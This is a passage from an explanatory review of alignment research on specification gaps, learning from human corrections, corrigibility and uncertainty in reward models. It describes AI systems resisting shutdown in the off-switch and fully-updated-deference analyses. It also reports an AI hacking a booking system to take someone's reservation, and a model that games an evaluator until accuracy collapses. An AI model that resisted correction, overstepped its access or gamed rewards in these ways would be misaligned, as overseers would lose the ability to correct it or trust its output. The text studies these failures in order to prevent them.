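Effort is the squared size of the push, k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and λ is a constant. "The same effect" means the same change in the features the robot knows about. Someone who wants the cup lower will push nearly straight down and waste little effort. Someone who pushes the arm sideways and lowers it only by accident could have lowered it the same amount with a smaller push. In a test with another 12 people, the estimates were significantly higher when the robot knew about the feature the person was correcting (p = 0.0017).

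The researchers used these results to convert an estimated β into a probability that the robot's features can explain a push. The robot then scales its learning rate by that probability, from the normal rate at a probability of 1 down to no learning at 0.

A user study compared this method with one with a fixed β. Twelve participants corrected the height or angle of a cup, and in half of the tasks the robot's candidate objectives omitted the feature being corrected.

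| Measure | Feature missing | Feature included |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the desired behaviour | Lower with estimated β (p = 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) |
| Amount that the learned weights wandered | Lower with estimated β (p = 0.0025) | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) |

Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046), but no significant difference in whether the robot completed the task correctly or understood what they wanted. This is expected because the method stops the robot from learning the wrong objective without teaching it the right one.

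The test conditions were favourable because the researchers told participants what to want and calibrated the method on pushes for which they already knew whether a feature was missing. Developers don't have that information about considerations they have overlooked, but they can copy part of the procedure by removing a known feature from the candidate set and checking whether β falls.

### When a rich candidate set hides the gap

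According to Bobu and colleagues, the biggest limit of their method is that a gap can look like slight human noise. This becomes more likely as the candidate set grows. In the three-path example, suppose we add an objective that rewards staying close to the kitchen wall, and the path far from the person's body runs along that wall. The new objective explains the demonstrations with a high β, and its error will show only when the person stands by the wall. The researchers recommend collecting more varied input, since a wrong objective is less likely to explain all of it.

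This problem is extreme in large reward models. In the two-reply example, a helpfulness objective predicts the raters' choices well, so β is high even though the objective omits privacy. The test can detect an omitted consideration only if that consideration affects what people do.

β also doesn't distinguish people who choose at random from people who follow a pattern that no candidate can represent. In the cycle of three replies with 70% majorities, for example, the even split that the best fit predicts for each pair is equivalent to β = 0. If raters were really choosing at random, the observed splits would also be even. It is therefore worth comparing the predicted choice rates with the observed ones, provided that enough people have judged the same pairs.

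### Errors in the model of human choice

A misfit can also come from a wrong assumption about how people choose. Bobu and colleagues say that their approach can't distinguish this from a missing objective. Both problems arise in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. Kaufmann and colleagues note that rewards generally can't be robustly identified from demonstrations. One reason is that the noisy-choice formula gives identical predictions if we reverse the signs of both the costs and β. Someone who wants the cup near the table and chooses well behaves like someone who wants it far away and reliably chooses badly. Methods usually rule out the second interpretation by assuming that β isn't negative.

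Less drastic mistakes can also change which reply a method picks. Suppose people value helpfulness and privacy equally, so the true w is 1, but they compare replies carefully when the difference is in helpfulness (β = 2) and carelessly when it is in privacy (β = 0.3). A method that assumes a single β will treat the carelessness as a sign that people value privacy less, and will estimate w as 0.3/2 = 0.15. That is below 0.2, so it picks Reply A. If β for privacy were 0.5, the estimate would be 0.25, and the method would still pick B. In both cases, collecting more comparisons of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it.

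This is not a specification gap, because privacy is in the objective and the true weight is among the candidates. Developers who see a persistent error should therefore check their model of the raters before looking for new features. Dragan similarly argues that uncertainty about the reward helps with accidental correlations in training data but not with systematically biased feedback. In one of Dragan's examples, a user asks an AI to book a table at a full restaurant. The AI hacks the booking system and replaces someone else's reservation. The user sees only a successful booking and gives the AI a thumbs-up.

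### Proposing what is missing

A low β indicates that the candidates are inadequate but doesn't identify what to add. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot could switch to a more expressive candidate set whenever β is low for every objective, though this would require more data and computation. Someone could instead propose a specific feature. In the three-path example, adding an objective for distance from the person's body would raise the probability of the observed path from 33% to 91% at β = 3.

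Language models can help to generate such proposals. Dragan recalls worrying about a decade ago that a cleaning robot might knock down a house of cards because nobody had told it not to. By 2024, Google's Gemini could predict that the owner would probably want to keep it, and Dragan was instead concerned that developers lacked a reliable way to turn such knowledge into the objective a system optimizes. One model rejected a plan to make people falsely believe they were happy when asked for "yes or no" and an explanation, but accepted it when asked only for "yes or no". Later models may be more consistent, but this inconsistency is a reason to use a language model's suggestions as a checklist and get the weights from people.

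In the two-reply example, developers could ask a model what might be wrong with giving out the colleague's address. If the answer includes privacy, they can add w to the objective, but they would still need people's overall comparisons to estimate w.

### What uncertainty does for deference

Several researchers hoped that uncertainty about the objective would also make AI systems accept correction. The idea comes from assistance games, in which an AI tries to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing them and treats the person's behaviour as evidence of them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a simple case in which a robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a person decides whether to switch it off.

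Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person always decides correctly, waiting is worth 6 on average, because the person allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad. The researchers prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the person is rational, and strictly better if the robot also gives some probability to both good and bad outcomes.

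The result changes when people make mistakes. If the person decides correctly with probability q, waiting is worth 10q − 4, which beats acting immediately only if q is above 60%. A robot that is certain the action is worth 10 prefers to act unless the person never makes mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a robot that learns a person's preferences from their messages. When the person is imperfectly rational, the robot leaves its off switch working only if it is uncertain.

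Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the robot is most valuable when its uncertainty matches the evidence. An overconfident robot is hard to correct, but designers can't solve this by making it as uncertain as possible, because it would then be ineffective.

A missing consideration can weaken the robot's incentive to wait, even if the robot is uncertain about everything else. Suppose an assistant's candidate objectives include helpfulness but not privacy, and a supervisor keeps blocking replies that contain home addresses. Under those candidates, the supervisor's decisions appear unrelated to the quality of the replies. If the assistant's estimate of q falls to 50%, waiting is worth only 1 and acting immediately is worth 2, so the assistant would stop consulting the supervisor even though the supervisor was right every time. With the method of Bobu and colleagues, the poor fit between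 the feedback and the candidates could have prompted the assistant to ask for clarification. Designers therefore have to decide in advance whether a system should treat unexplained corrections as human error or as a sign that its candidate objectives are missing something.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied this trade-off and showed that a robot that infers an imperfectly rational person's preferences can do better than one that follows literal orders. They also examined how performance suffers if the robot has the wrong features or misjudges the person's rationality, and they suggested erring on the side of obedience.

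*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a programming error can eliminate a robot's incentive to obey. In one of the paper's games, a safe action is worth 1, and a risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. There is a 10% chance that a sign error makes the robot value the bad outcome at 54 instead of −50. The faulty robot then takes the risky action whatever the person says, even if told to shut down. The robot is faulty and the outcome is bad 5% of the time, which causes an average loss of 2.5. Since no action is worth more than 2, people are better off not using the robot.

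Carey also describes how a robot could pass a check on its own model and still be wrong. In a proposal by Milli and colleagues, the robot follows orders for a while, then continues to defer if its model predicts those orders badly. Suppose the robot represents a good action and a bad one as the same action. The person chooses the good one every time, and the robot appears to predict this perfectly, but when it starts to act for itself, it always performs the bad one.

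### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has raised a further objection, the problem of fully updated deference. Uncertainty gives an AI a reason to defer only while people can tell it something useful. If it can learn the same thing another way, it may do better to resist shutdown, finish learning, and then act on its conclusions. In the off-switch example, if the person decides correctly 90% of the time, waiting is worth 5, but disabling the switch, finding out for certain whether the action is good, and then deciding is worth 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this possibility in their original paper, which models the person's decision as the only source of information about the objective.

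*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the objection with an AI that has three theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer rushes to switch it off. The AI concludes that the blue paperclip theory was wrong, but its other two theories are wrong too. If it resists shutdown and investigates further, it will become confident in one of them and pursue it.

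The article also reports an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, a leading advocate of assistance games. Russell argued that learning human values is much easier than writing them all down, just as writing an algorithm for square roots is easier than guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agreed that this was progress towards an AI with the right values, but said it was not progress towards one that accepts shutdown if it learns the wrong ones. Russell maintained that the AI would let people switch it off, for the reasons given in the original work, because it starts from a weak prior and converges only gradually.

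Much of this dispute depends on whether the candidate set contains people's true preferences. If it does, and the AI has a correct model of how people behave, further learning should lead it towards those preferences. An AI that eventually stopped deferring would then at least be pursuing the right objective. If the true preferences are missing, the AI's uncertainty can shrink while its error remains, as happens with more helpfulness ratings in the two-reply example. Gradual learning might still give people time to notice the problem, but an AI that can foresee what it will learn may have a reason to avoid shutdown before it has finished learning.

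Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown mechanism that programmers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. In the game with the sign error, a robot that must obey shutdown orders gives people an expected value of 0.9 if they use it carefully. This advantage disappears if the faulty robot can avoid situations in which people can switch it off. A large enough reward for shutting down makes even a correctly programmed robot shut down instead of doing its job.

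*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also relies on more than uncertainty. It specifies a small set of utilities and proves that they are sufficient for an AI to accept correction in a version of the off-switch game where neither side sees everything. In the formal model, the switch still works if the AI would end up off after it waits and a person orders it to stop. That condition doesn't include helpfulness or privacy, so designers can state it without a complete list of what people value.

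## Reading the uncertainty of a reward model

The robots in the previous section chose among a short list of objectives that their designers could inspect. A large reward model has no such list, only many parameters and a score for each reply. Developers who want to know how far to trust a score need an additional method to estimate its uncertainty. A low estimate may mean that the score is right, or that the method cannot detect the error.

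### How the methods produce a figure

*RewardUQ* (2026), a framework from ETH Zurich for comparing these methods, expresses the common ones in the same form. Each method assigns a reply a reward r and an uncertainty u, and reports a range from r − βu to r + βu. Developers choose β, so the width of the range is partly a convention.

Most developers use an ensemble. In a version that needs little compute, a frozen language model turns the prompt and reply into an embedding, which is a long list of numbers, and several small networks called heads each compute a reward from it. The mean of their rewards is r and the standard deviation is u. Suppose five heads in the two-reply example give Reply A rewards of 7.8, 7.9, 8.0, 8.1 and 8.2. The ensemble's reward is then 8.0 with an uncertainty of 0.16, although the true quality is 3.

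These heads learn from the same comparisons and take the same embedding as input. They differ only in their random starting values, so u measures how much the score depends on those values. Other versions vary more of the model. A LoRA ensemble gives each member its own small set of adjustments to the language model's layers. Monte Carlo dropout trains one model and scores each reply several times, each time with a random part of the embedding switched off.

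The members of a reward model ensemble need a common baseline, because comparisons determine only the differences between rewards. If one of two members scores every reply 10 points higher than the other, the standard deviation of their scores is about 7, even though they always agree on which reply is better. *RewardUQ* prevents such offsets with a penalty that keeps rewards centred on zero.

A Bayesian last layer uses a single head, which multiplies each number in the embedding z by a weight and adds up the results. The method then estimates how tightly the training comparisons pin down the weights:

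u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H = Σ (z₊ − z₋)(z₊ − z₋)ᵀ + λI

The sum runs over the training pairs, z₊ and z₋ are the embeddings of the winning and losing replies, and λ is the strength of a prior assumption that the weights are close to zero. Suppose one number in the embedding is 1 if a reply contains a home address and 0 otherwise, and ignore the rest. If λ is 1 and no training pair has an address in only one of its replies, a reply with an address has an uncertainty of 1. If 10,000 pairs do, the uncertainty falls to 0.01.

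Swapping the winner and loser of any pair leaves H unchanged, so in this version u depends on which replies raters compared, but not on which they chose or what they were asked to judge. A fuller version gives more weight to pairs with close predicted scores, so the choices affect u indirectly. Developers can use the method to spot a kind of reply that was rare in training. But if raters compared thousands of replies with and without addresses, the uncertainty about addresses will be low even if the raters judged only helpfulness.

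Conformal prediction builds an interval from a model's record on cases with known answers. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a reward model to predict quantiles, which divide the possible rewards for a reply into segments of equal probability. They then count how many neighbouring segments it takes to cover each actual reward in a separate calibration set, always using the shortest available block. With 99 calibration replies and a target of 90%, they would take the 90th smallest count and report a block of that many segments for every new reply. The resulting interval covers the actual reward at least 90% of the time.

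This guarantee requires the new replies to be exchangeable with the calibration replies, which roughly means that both come from the same source. Training a policy undermines this assumption because it changes the policy's replies. The 90% is also an average, so coverage could be much lower for one type of reply. Pan and colleagues prove a guarantee for individual replies only as the amount of calibration data approaches infinity, and only if the predicted quantiles become accurate.

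The "actual reward" is whatever label the calibration set contains. In the two-reply example, helpfulness ratings for Reply A have a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 1, so the interval that will contain 90% of new ratings runs from about 6.4 to 9.6. The reply's true quality of 3 is far outside it. The interval would stay wide even with unlimited data, as would the score distributions of Siththaranjan and colleagues.

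### How the methods compare

The researchers behind *RewardUQ* tested two kinds of ensemble, dropout and a Bayesian last layer. They trained each on three preference datasets with about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons, starting from language models of various sizes, and then tested them on RewardBench, a public set of preferred and rejected replies. A prediction counts as confident if the ranges for the two replies don't overlap. The main score rewards confident correct predictions and penalizes confident mistakes:

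score = C₊ / (a + 0.2(1 − a)) − C₋ / ((1 − a) + 0.2a)

Here a is the model's accuracy, C₊ is the share of all predictions that are confident and right, and C₋ is the share that are confident and wrong. A model with a = 0.8, C₊ = 0.5 and C₋ = 0.05 would score 0.46.

The Bayesian last layer did best in most settings, but an ensemble of heads beat it on one of the three datasets. The choice of starting model made more difference than the choice of method. Methods that read a frozen embedding improved a lot when the starting model already had extensive training as a reward model, but did worse than LoRA ensembles and dropout when it was a general-purpose model. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

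For the two models examined closely, all the methods had similar calibration. Predicted preference probabilities differed from observed frequencies by less than 10 percentage points on average, and the error of the upper and lower bounds was below 1 percentage point. The low error of the bounds is weaker evidence of good calibration than it seems, because it counts only observed frequencies that fall outside the bounds. A method that always reported bounds of 0% and 100% would have no error.

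These scores treat the labels in the test set as correct. If those labels came from raters who considered only helpfulness, a confident preference for Reply A would count as correct. *RewardUQ* can therefore help developers choose a method for measuring statistical uncertainty, but a high score is not evidence against a specification gap. *RewardUQ* also doesn't test whether the figures remain reliable when a policy trains against the reward model.

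### What the spread of predictions leaves out

According to Jiménez and colleagues, the methods miss part of the error even when the labels measure the right thing. Their argument starts from a standard decomposition. Suppose we could collect many datasets of the same size and train a model on each. For any input, the average squared error of the predictions would be

noise in the data + (average prediction − true mean)² + variance of the predictions

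The middle term is the squared bias. Neural networks have this bias even when they could represent the true function, because training on limited data requires regularization, which discourages complicated functions. An ensemble can't detect it, because all its members are biased in the same direction.

The bias doesn't vanish from the reported figures, however. Many models predict the amount of noise as well as the mean, and they learn it from the gaps between their own predictions and the data. The noise estimate therefore settles near

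true noise variance + (prediction − true mean)²

If the true noise variance is 0.04 and the prediction is off by 0.5, the model will estimate a noise variance of 0.29. A developer who trusts the label "aleatoric" would conclude that most of the error is irreducible, when a better model could remove it.

Jiménez and colleagues demonstrate this with a curve that is hard to learn on one side and noisy on the other:

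y = sin(1 / (5(x + 0.16)³)) + noise with standard deviation x²

For x below 0.4, the curve swings rapidly and the noise is small, with a standard deviation of only 0.04 at x = 0.2. Above 0.4, the curve is simple but the noise is large. The researchers trained an ensemble of 10 networks on data from this curve. Below 0.4, the networks smoothed over the swings, so their predictions were wrong. Their noise estimates were high there, although there was almost no noise, and their estimates of epistemic uncertainty were low despite the wrong predictions.

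The ensemble's spread also left out part of the variance. Its members had different random seeds but the same data, so the spread didn't capture how much the predictions would change with another sample. To measure this, the researchers generated 20 datasets and trained 10 networks on each. The predictions varied more across these 200 networks than within the ensemble. Every other method they tested also underestimated this variation, including ensembles whose members train on resampled data. The researchers found the same problems on a real dataset.

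They recommend treating an epistemic estimate as a lower bound on the uncertainty that could be reduced, and checking for bias separately with held-out data or expert knowledge. Held-out data would expose the missed swings in the sine curve but not the fault in the two-reply example, because a model that predicts 8 for Reply A has no bias relative to the helpfulness ratings.

### Can the figures be trusted locally?

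Hoarau (2026) replies in *Can We Trust Our Models?* that uncertainty estimates can still be reliable in a more limited sense. Hoarau considers models that output a spread of probabilities for a yes-or-no outcome, such as the predictions of an ensemble's members. The model is epistemically calibrated if, among all cases where it outputs the same spread, the frequency of the outcome equals the mean of the spread.

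This makes the variance meaningful. If φ stands for the members' predictions and p for the observed frequency, then

average of (p − φ)² = variance of φ + (p − mean of φ)²

If the model is epistemically calibrated, the last term is zero and the reported variance equals the members' actual average squared error. Hoarau also proves that the spread of such a model adds no information about the outcome beyond the mean.

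Hoarau describes the two positions as complementary, saying that bias prevents a complete estimate of epistemic uncertainty globally, but that an epistemically calibrated model can be trusted locally. The positions differ in what they compare the prediction with. Suppose every member of an ensemble predicts 70% for two equally common types of question whose true probabilities are 50% and 90%. The outcome occurs 70% of the time across both types, so the ensemble is epistemically calibrated with a reported variance of zero. By the standard of Jiménez and colleagues, it is wrong by 20 percentage points on every question.

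Epistemic calibration can be tested, unlike bias with respect to the unknown truth. Hoarau groups cases for which each ensemble member makes similar predictions, then compares the reported variance in each group with the squared error. The number of possible groups grows exponentially with ensemble size, so in practice one has to cluster the predictions. Calibration in the experiments depended heavily on whether the model suited the data. Bayesian logistic regression, which draws a straight boundary between two classes, was almost perfectly calibrated on artificial data with such a boundary. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it was the second worst of the methods designed for this kind of estimate, while dropout did well.

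A reward model could pass Hoarau's test and still have a specification gap. In the two-reply example, a single rating of A is higher than a single rating of B about 76% of the time. If every member of an ensemble predicts 76%, the ensemble is epistemically calibrated for the helpfulness ratings, but it ranks the wrong reply higher.

### Errors that judges share

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show exactly which errors disagreement can reveal. They consider a panel of J judges, which may be reward models or language models asked to grade replies. In a simple case, judge j gives a reply the score

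score = q + c + uⱼ

where q is the reply's true quality, c is an error that all the judges share, and uⱼ is the judge's own error. The errors average zero across replies, are independent of one another, and the judges' own errors have equal variance.

Averaging the scores gives q + c + (average of the uⱼ). The own errors partly cancel, but the shared error doesn't:

variance of the panel's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

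We can measure disagreement as the average squared distance between the judges' scores and the panel's mean. Since q and c are the same in every score, they drop out when we subtract the mean:

expected disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) × Var(u)

Disagreement therefore contains no trace of the shared error. The table compares two panels of five judges.

| | Own-error variance | Shared-error variance | Disagreement | Panel's error variance |
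|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied panel | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Uniform panel | 0.1 | 1 | 0.08 | 1.02 |

The uniform panel disagrees a tenth as much as the varied panel, but its error variance is about five times as large. A developer who used disagreement as a warning sign would trust the wrong panel. Adding judges to the uniform panel would not help much, since even an infinite number would leave it with an error variance of 1.

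The difference matters more when developers search for high scores. Suppose they generate K replies and keep the one with the highest panel score. Afrin and Shihab show that if the panel's errors have variance v and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, that score will overstate the reply's quality by at most √(2v ln K) on average. For 32 replies, this limit is about 1.2 for the varied panel and 2.7 for the uniform one.

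### Why the scores can't reveal a shared error

One might hope that a cleverer statistic than disagreement could detect the shared error. Afrin and Shihab prove that none can without further assumptions. Take any function h that assigns a number to each reply and averages zero. Add h to the true quality of every reply and subtract it from the shared error. Each judge's score is the same as before, because

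(q + h) + (c − h) + uⱼ = q + c + uⱼ

The two situations differ in which replies are good, but they produce identical scores, so any calculation that uses only the scores gives the same answer in both.

In the two-reply example, suppose five judges all give A a score of 8 and B a score of 7. These scores may be the true qualities. But if h is −2.5 for A and 2.5 for B, the true qualities are 5.5 and 9.5, and B is better by 4, as it really is in the example. (The example's true values of 3 and 7 are both 2.5 lower, but a constant shift doesn't affect the choice.) The judges' scores fit both cases equally well.

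Developers can get around this result by assuming more about how the errors arise. Afrin and Shihab mention CARE, a method that models true quality and shared distortions as separate hidden factors and can recover them if its structural assumptions hold. The scores alone can't justify those assumptions, so developers have to justify them some other way. Alternatively, developers can use an outside anchor, a measure of quality that doesn't come from the panel.

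### Using outside anchors

An exact anchor would reveal the shared error, but most anchors have errors of their own. Suppose an anchor reports q + η, where η is noise with variance τ², independent of the judges' errors. If we subtract the anchor from each judge's score, η appears in every difference and looks like a shared error. The panel's measured error variance rises by τ², while the judges' disagreement stays the same. With τ² = 1, the varied panel would appear to have an error variance of 1.2, which is higher than the uniform panel's true error variance.

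Afrin and Shihab correct for this with two anchors. Let e be the panel's error and η₁ and η₂ the errors of the anchors. We measure the panel's error once against each anchor, multiply the two results for each reply, and average:

average of (e − η₁)(e − η₂) = Var(e) + Cov(η₁, η₂) − Cov(e, η₁) − Cov(e, η₂)

If the anchors' errors are independent of each other and of the panel's errors, all three covariances are zero and only the panel's true error variance remains.

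The correction fails badly if the anchors share the panel's blind spot. If both anchors contain the shared error c plus independent noise, the formula gives 1.02 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0.02 for the uniform panel, so a very unreliable panel looks almost perfect. This would happen if the developers in the two-reply example used two more groups of helpfulness raters as anchors. They would need an anchor that reflects privacy, such as a review by people whose addresses might appear in the replies.

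Afrin and Shihab consider the method most credible when the anchors work in different ways, for example an exact checker and a separate language model. Using models from different companies may not be enough. They cite Kohli, who found that nine leading judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent votes. In Afrin and Shihab's own tests, two anchors from different families ranked answers to maths problems somewhat similarly (a correlation of 0.42), but their rankings on open-ended prompts had a correlation of −0.21. Developers would most need anchors for open-ended prompts, since they can check maths answers directly.

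Good anchors also have to cover many cases. Afrin and Shihab derived a guaranteed upper limit on the panel's error variance and applied it to maths problems, with exact answers as one anchor. The typical estimate was 0.017, but with only 80 pairs of replies, the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61. They calculated that reducing the allowance to the size of the estimate would take around 100,000 pairs.

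### What happened when models trained against ensembles

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied the errors that reward models share. They pretrained a language model five times with different random seeds, then trained five reward models from each result. All 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data, but their scores diverged once a policy began to produce replies that one of them scored highly. Reward models with different pretraining diverged the most, so the researchers expected them to make the better ensemble.

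When reward models were used to pick the best of many summaries of Reddit posts, a single reward model's choices beat the original model's summaries 85.3% of the time. Ensembles whose members shared their pretraining won 87.3% of the time, and ensembles whose members were pretrained separately won 90%. The evaluator was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data. A separate language model without that training also rated the ensembles higher, but its ratings showed more cases in which further reinforcement learning made the outputs worse. This suggests that the first evaluator shared some of the errors it was supposed to measure.

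Even the most varied ensembles shared errors. With a helpfulness ensemble, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original post. Summaries rewarded for factual accuracy instead became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad replies but tend to underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

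Shared errors like these aren't necessarily specification gaps. Lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers in the preference data, so the raters had shown no preference for them. Developers could show raters the new list-filled answers and ask the original question again. If the raters dislike the lists, more of these ratings will correct the reward model. If they approve of answers that are bad for some other reason, the question leaves something out.

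Afrin and Shihab found similarly mixed results in their audits of real reward models. In one audit, they compared all 31 panels they could form from five judges. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems, and each panel chose one answer per problem. The full panel chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average, and its scores overstated quality less. But it chose a correct answer for only 10% of the problems, although one was available for about 37%. None of the other methods they tried for combining scores clearly improved on a plain average. Only 3% of the small model's answers were correct, so these percentages may not carry over to stronger systems.

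An earlier audit estimated that four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. The audit used another reward model as the anchor, so some of the apparent shared error may have been the anchor's noise.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a language model to solve school maths problems without showing it the answers. The reward was the probability that an evaluator would answer "Yes" to the question "Is the answer correct?" Accuracy first rose from about 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, it collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to assert that its answer was the only logical conclusion, or to repeat the answer many times.

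The researchers then averaged the judgments of four evaluators: the model itself and three others from different developers. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy collapsed again because the model found patterns that most of the evaluators accepted. When the researchers gave the evaluator the true answer for 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable, and even 1% prevented most of the damage. This is encouraging for tasks where developers can obtain a few reliable answers. It's less clear how well it would work for a quality such as privacy, where those answers would themselves be disputed human judgments.

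### When ensembles do help

Ensembles are useful when their members' errors are independent. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a result for developers who draw n reward models independently from the same training process, average their rewards, and train a policy that is optimal for that average under a KL penalty. As n grows, the policy's true performance approaches what it would be with the process's average reward model, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Four times as many reward models would roughly halve the gap.

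If the reward models are unbiased (their errors average to zero for every reply), the policy approaches the performance it would have with the true reward. If they share a bias, the policy approaches the performance of one trained on the biased average. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use this to explain the results of Eisenstein and colleagues, but they ran no ensemble experiments of their own.

The theorem is most informative when the KL penalty is strong. The gap is at most a constant times the average difference between the rewards. In the worst case, that constant is e^(2M/λ)/λ, where M is the largest possible reward and λ is now the strength of the penalty. With rewards between −1 and 1, the constant is about 7 for λ = 1 but nearly 5 billion for λ = 0.1. The actual gap may be far smaller, but when the penalty is weak, developers can't use the theorem to work out how many unbiased reward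 models would be enough.

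## Lowering rewards where the model is uncertain

Training moves a policy towards the replies that score highest, and some of those score highly only because the reward model overrates them. A common defence is pessimism, which lowers the reward where the model is uncertain. Liu and colleagues give its general form as r − λs, where r is the learned reward, s is an uncertainty score and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This helps against a specification gap only if s happens to be high for the replies that the reward model overrates because of the gap.

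### How much to subtract

Developers with an ensemble have mostly used three rules of thumb: average the members' scores, take the lowest score, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the average. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives all three from one formula.

They start with a reward model that gives each reply a probability distribution p over possible rewards. An imaginary adversary may replace p with another distribution Q to make the reply look worse, but pays a price β for each unit of Kullback–Leibler divergence between Q and p. The reply's effective reward is what remains after the adversary's best move:

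effective reward = minimum over Q of [average reward under Q + β × KL(Q‖p)]

If changes were free, the adversary would put all the probability on the worst possible reward. With the charge, the best move is to multiply each reward's probability by a factor that grows as the reward falls, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1:

Q(r) ∝ p(r) × e^(−r/β)

When we substitute this Q into the first formula, the average reward under Q cancels and leaves

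effective reward = −β × log(average of e^(−r/β) under p)

Suppose a reply is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0, and β is 5. The adversary raises the probability of 0 from 50% to 88%, and the effective reward is 2.8, compared with an average of 5 under the original probabilities.

The rules of thumb are special cases. If β is very large, the adversary can't afford any change and the effective reward is the mean. As β approaches 0, changes become almost free and the effective reward approaches the lowest score in the ensemble. If p is a normal distribution, the formula becomes exactly

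effective reward = mean − variance/(2β)

For other distributions, the variance formula is an approximation and can lower the reward too much. Suppose eight of ten reward models give a reply 8 and two give it 2. With β = 0.5, the exact formula gives 2.8, while the variance formula gives 0.4, which is lower than any of the ten scores. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance formula as a default, because a typical ensemble of three to ten members is too small to estimate the distribution's shape in more detail. Even the variance estimate is rough, with a relative error of about 71% for five members.

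The derivation doesn't determine β. For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues set it equal to the coefficient of the KL penalty on the policy, but they point out that the two serve different purposes and needn't be equal. They also show that a distribution over rewards doesn't by itself justify pessimism. A Bayesian derivation that averages over the uncertainty instead of assuming an adversary gives the same formula with the signs reversed, so for a normal distribution the result is mean + variance/(2β), and uncertainty raises the reward. Developers choose the pessimistic version to protect against reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores without real improvements in quality.

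### What the adversary can't do

Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite if Q gives any probability to a reward that has zero probability under p. The adversary can therefore only reweight rewards that are possible under the model, however small the penalty on divergence.

In the two-reply example, suppose raters have judged many replies that contain an address but few that refer the user to an employer. Five reward models trained on these helpfulness ratings give Reply A scores of 8.0, 8.1, 7.9, 8.0 and 8.0, and Reply B scores of 7, 6, 8, 7 and 7. The variances are 0.005 and 0.5. With β = 0.5, the variance formula subtracts exactly the variance.

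| Rule | Reply A | Reply B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8.0 | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Variance formula, β = 0.5 | 7.995 | 6.5 | 1.495 |
| Exact formula, β = 0.5 | 7.996 | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Lowest score | 7.9 | 6.0 | 1.9 |

Every pessimistic rule strengthens the wrong preference for A, because the reward models are less uncertain about replies that violate privacy than about replies that respect it. No value of β makes B score higher under the exact formula, since A's effective reward is always at least 7.9 and B's is at most 7. A's true quality is 3, far below any of the ensemble's estimates.

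A normal distribution doesn't formally rule out any reward, but this makes little practical difference. Lowering A from 8 to 3 would require a β of 0.0005, and the same β would lower B to −493.

Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the effective reward is only as informative as the distribution it is computed from, and ask for variances that track true epistemic uncertainty. As with Hoarau's calibration test, an ensemble could have variances that track true epistemic uncertainty about helpfulness and still pick A.

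### Assuming that errors come with uncertainty

Pessimistic methods work if the reward model is uncertain wherever it is badly wrong. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, states this assumption outright:

expected size of the error ≤ f(σₘ, σₕ)

Here σₘ is the disagreement among models, σₕ is the disagreement among annotators, and f increases with both. In the two-reply example, the error is 5 for A and 0 for B. The models disagree less about A, and the annotators' ratings vary equally for both replies. Any f that satisfies the assumption must therefore be at least 5 for A, and at least as high for B as for A. Developers can't use such a bound to tell which of the two rewards to distrust.

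Singha's method divides the estimated value of an action by a number that grows with both kinds of disagreement. With the settings in the main experiments, the score is

mean value / (1 + σₘ + σₕ)

Singha tested this method on an agent that moves around a 10-by-10 grid. The agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and loses 0.1 for each step. Three trap squares give a reward of 4, although the true objective penalizes visiting them. The agent used five value estimates and three simulated annotators. In the last 100 training episodes, it visited traps 274 times on average, compared with about 4,290 times for a standard algorithm, a reduction of 93.6%. Three more conservative algorithms, which ignore annotator disagreement, made between 4,301 and 4,367 visits.

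Singha programmed the simulated annotators to disagree most in the traps. Two had constant noise, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3. The third had a standard deviation of 1.0 in the traps and 0.2 elsewhere. If their errors are independent, the expected variance among the three is 0.37 in a trap and 0.05 elsewhere, so their disagreement marked the squares the agent was supposed to avoid. The experiment is good evidence that discounting works when disagreement coincides with the exploitable reward, but it doesn't measure how often that happens with real annotators. A harder test would use annotators who all mistake the traps for good squares.

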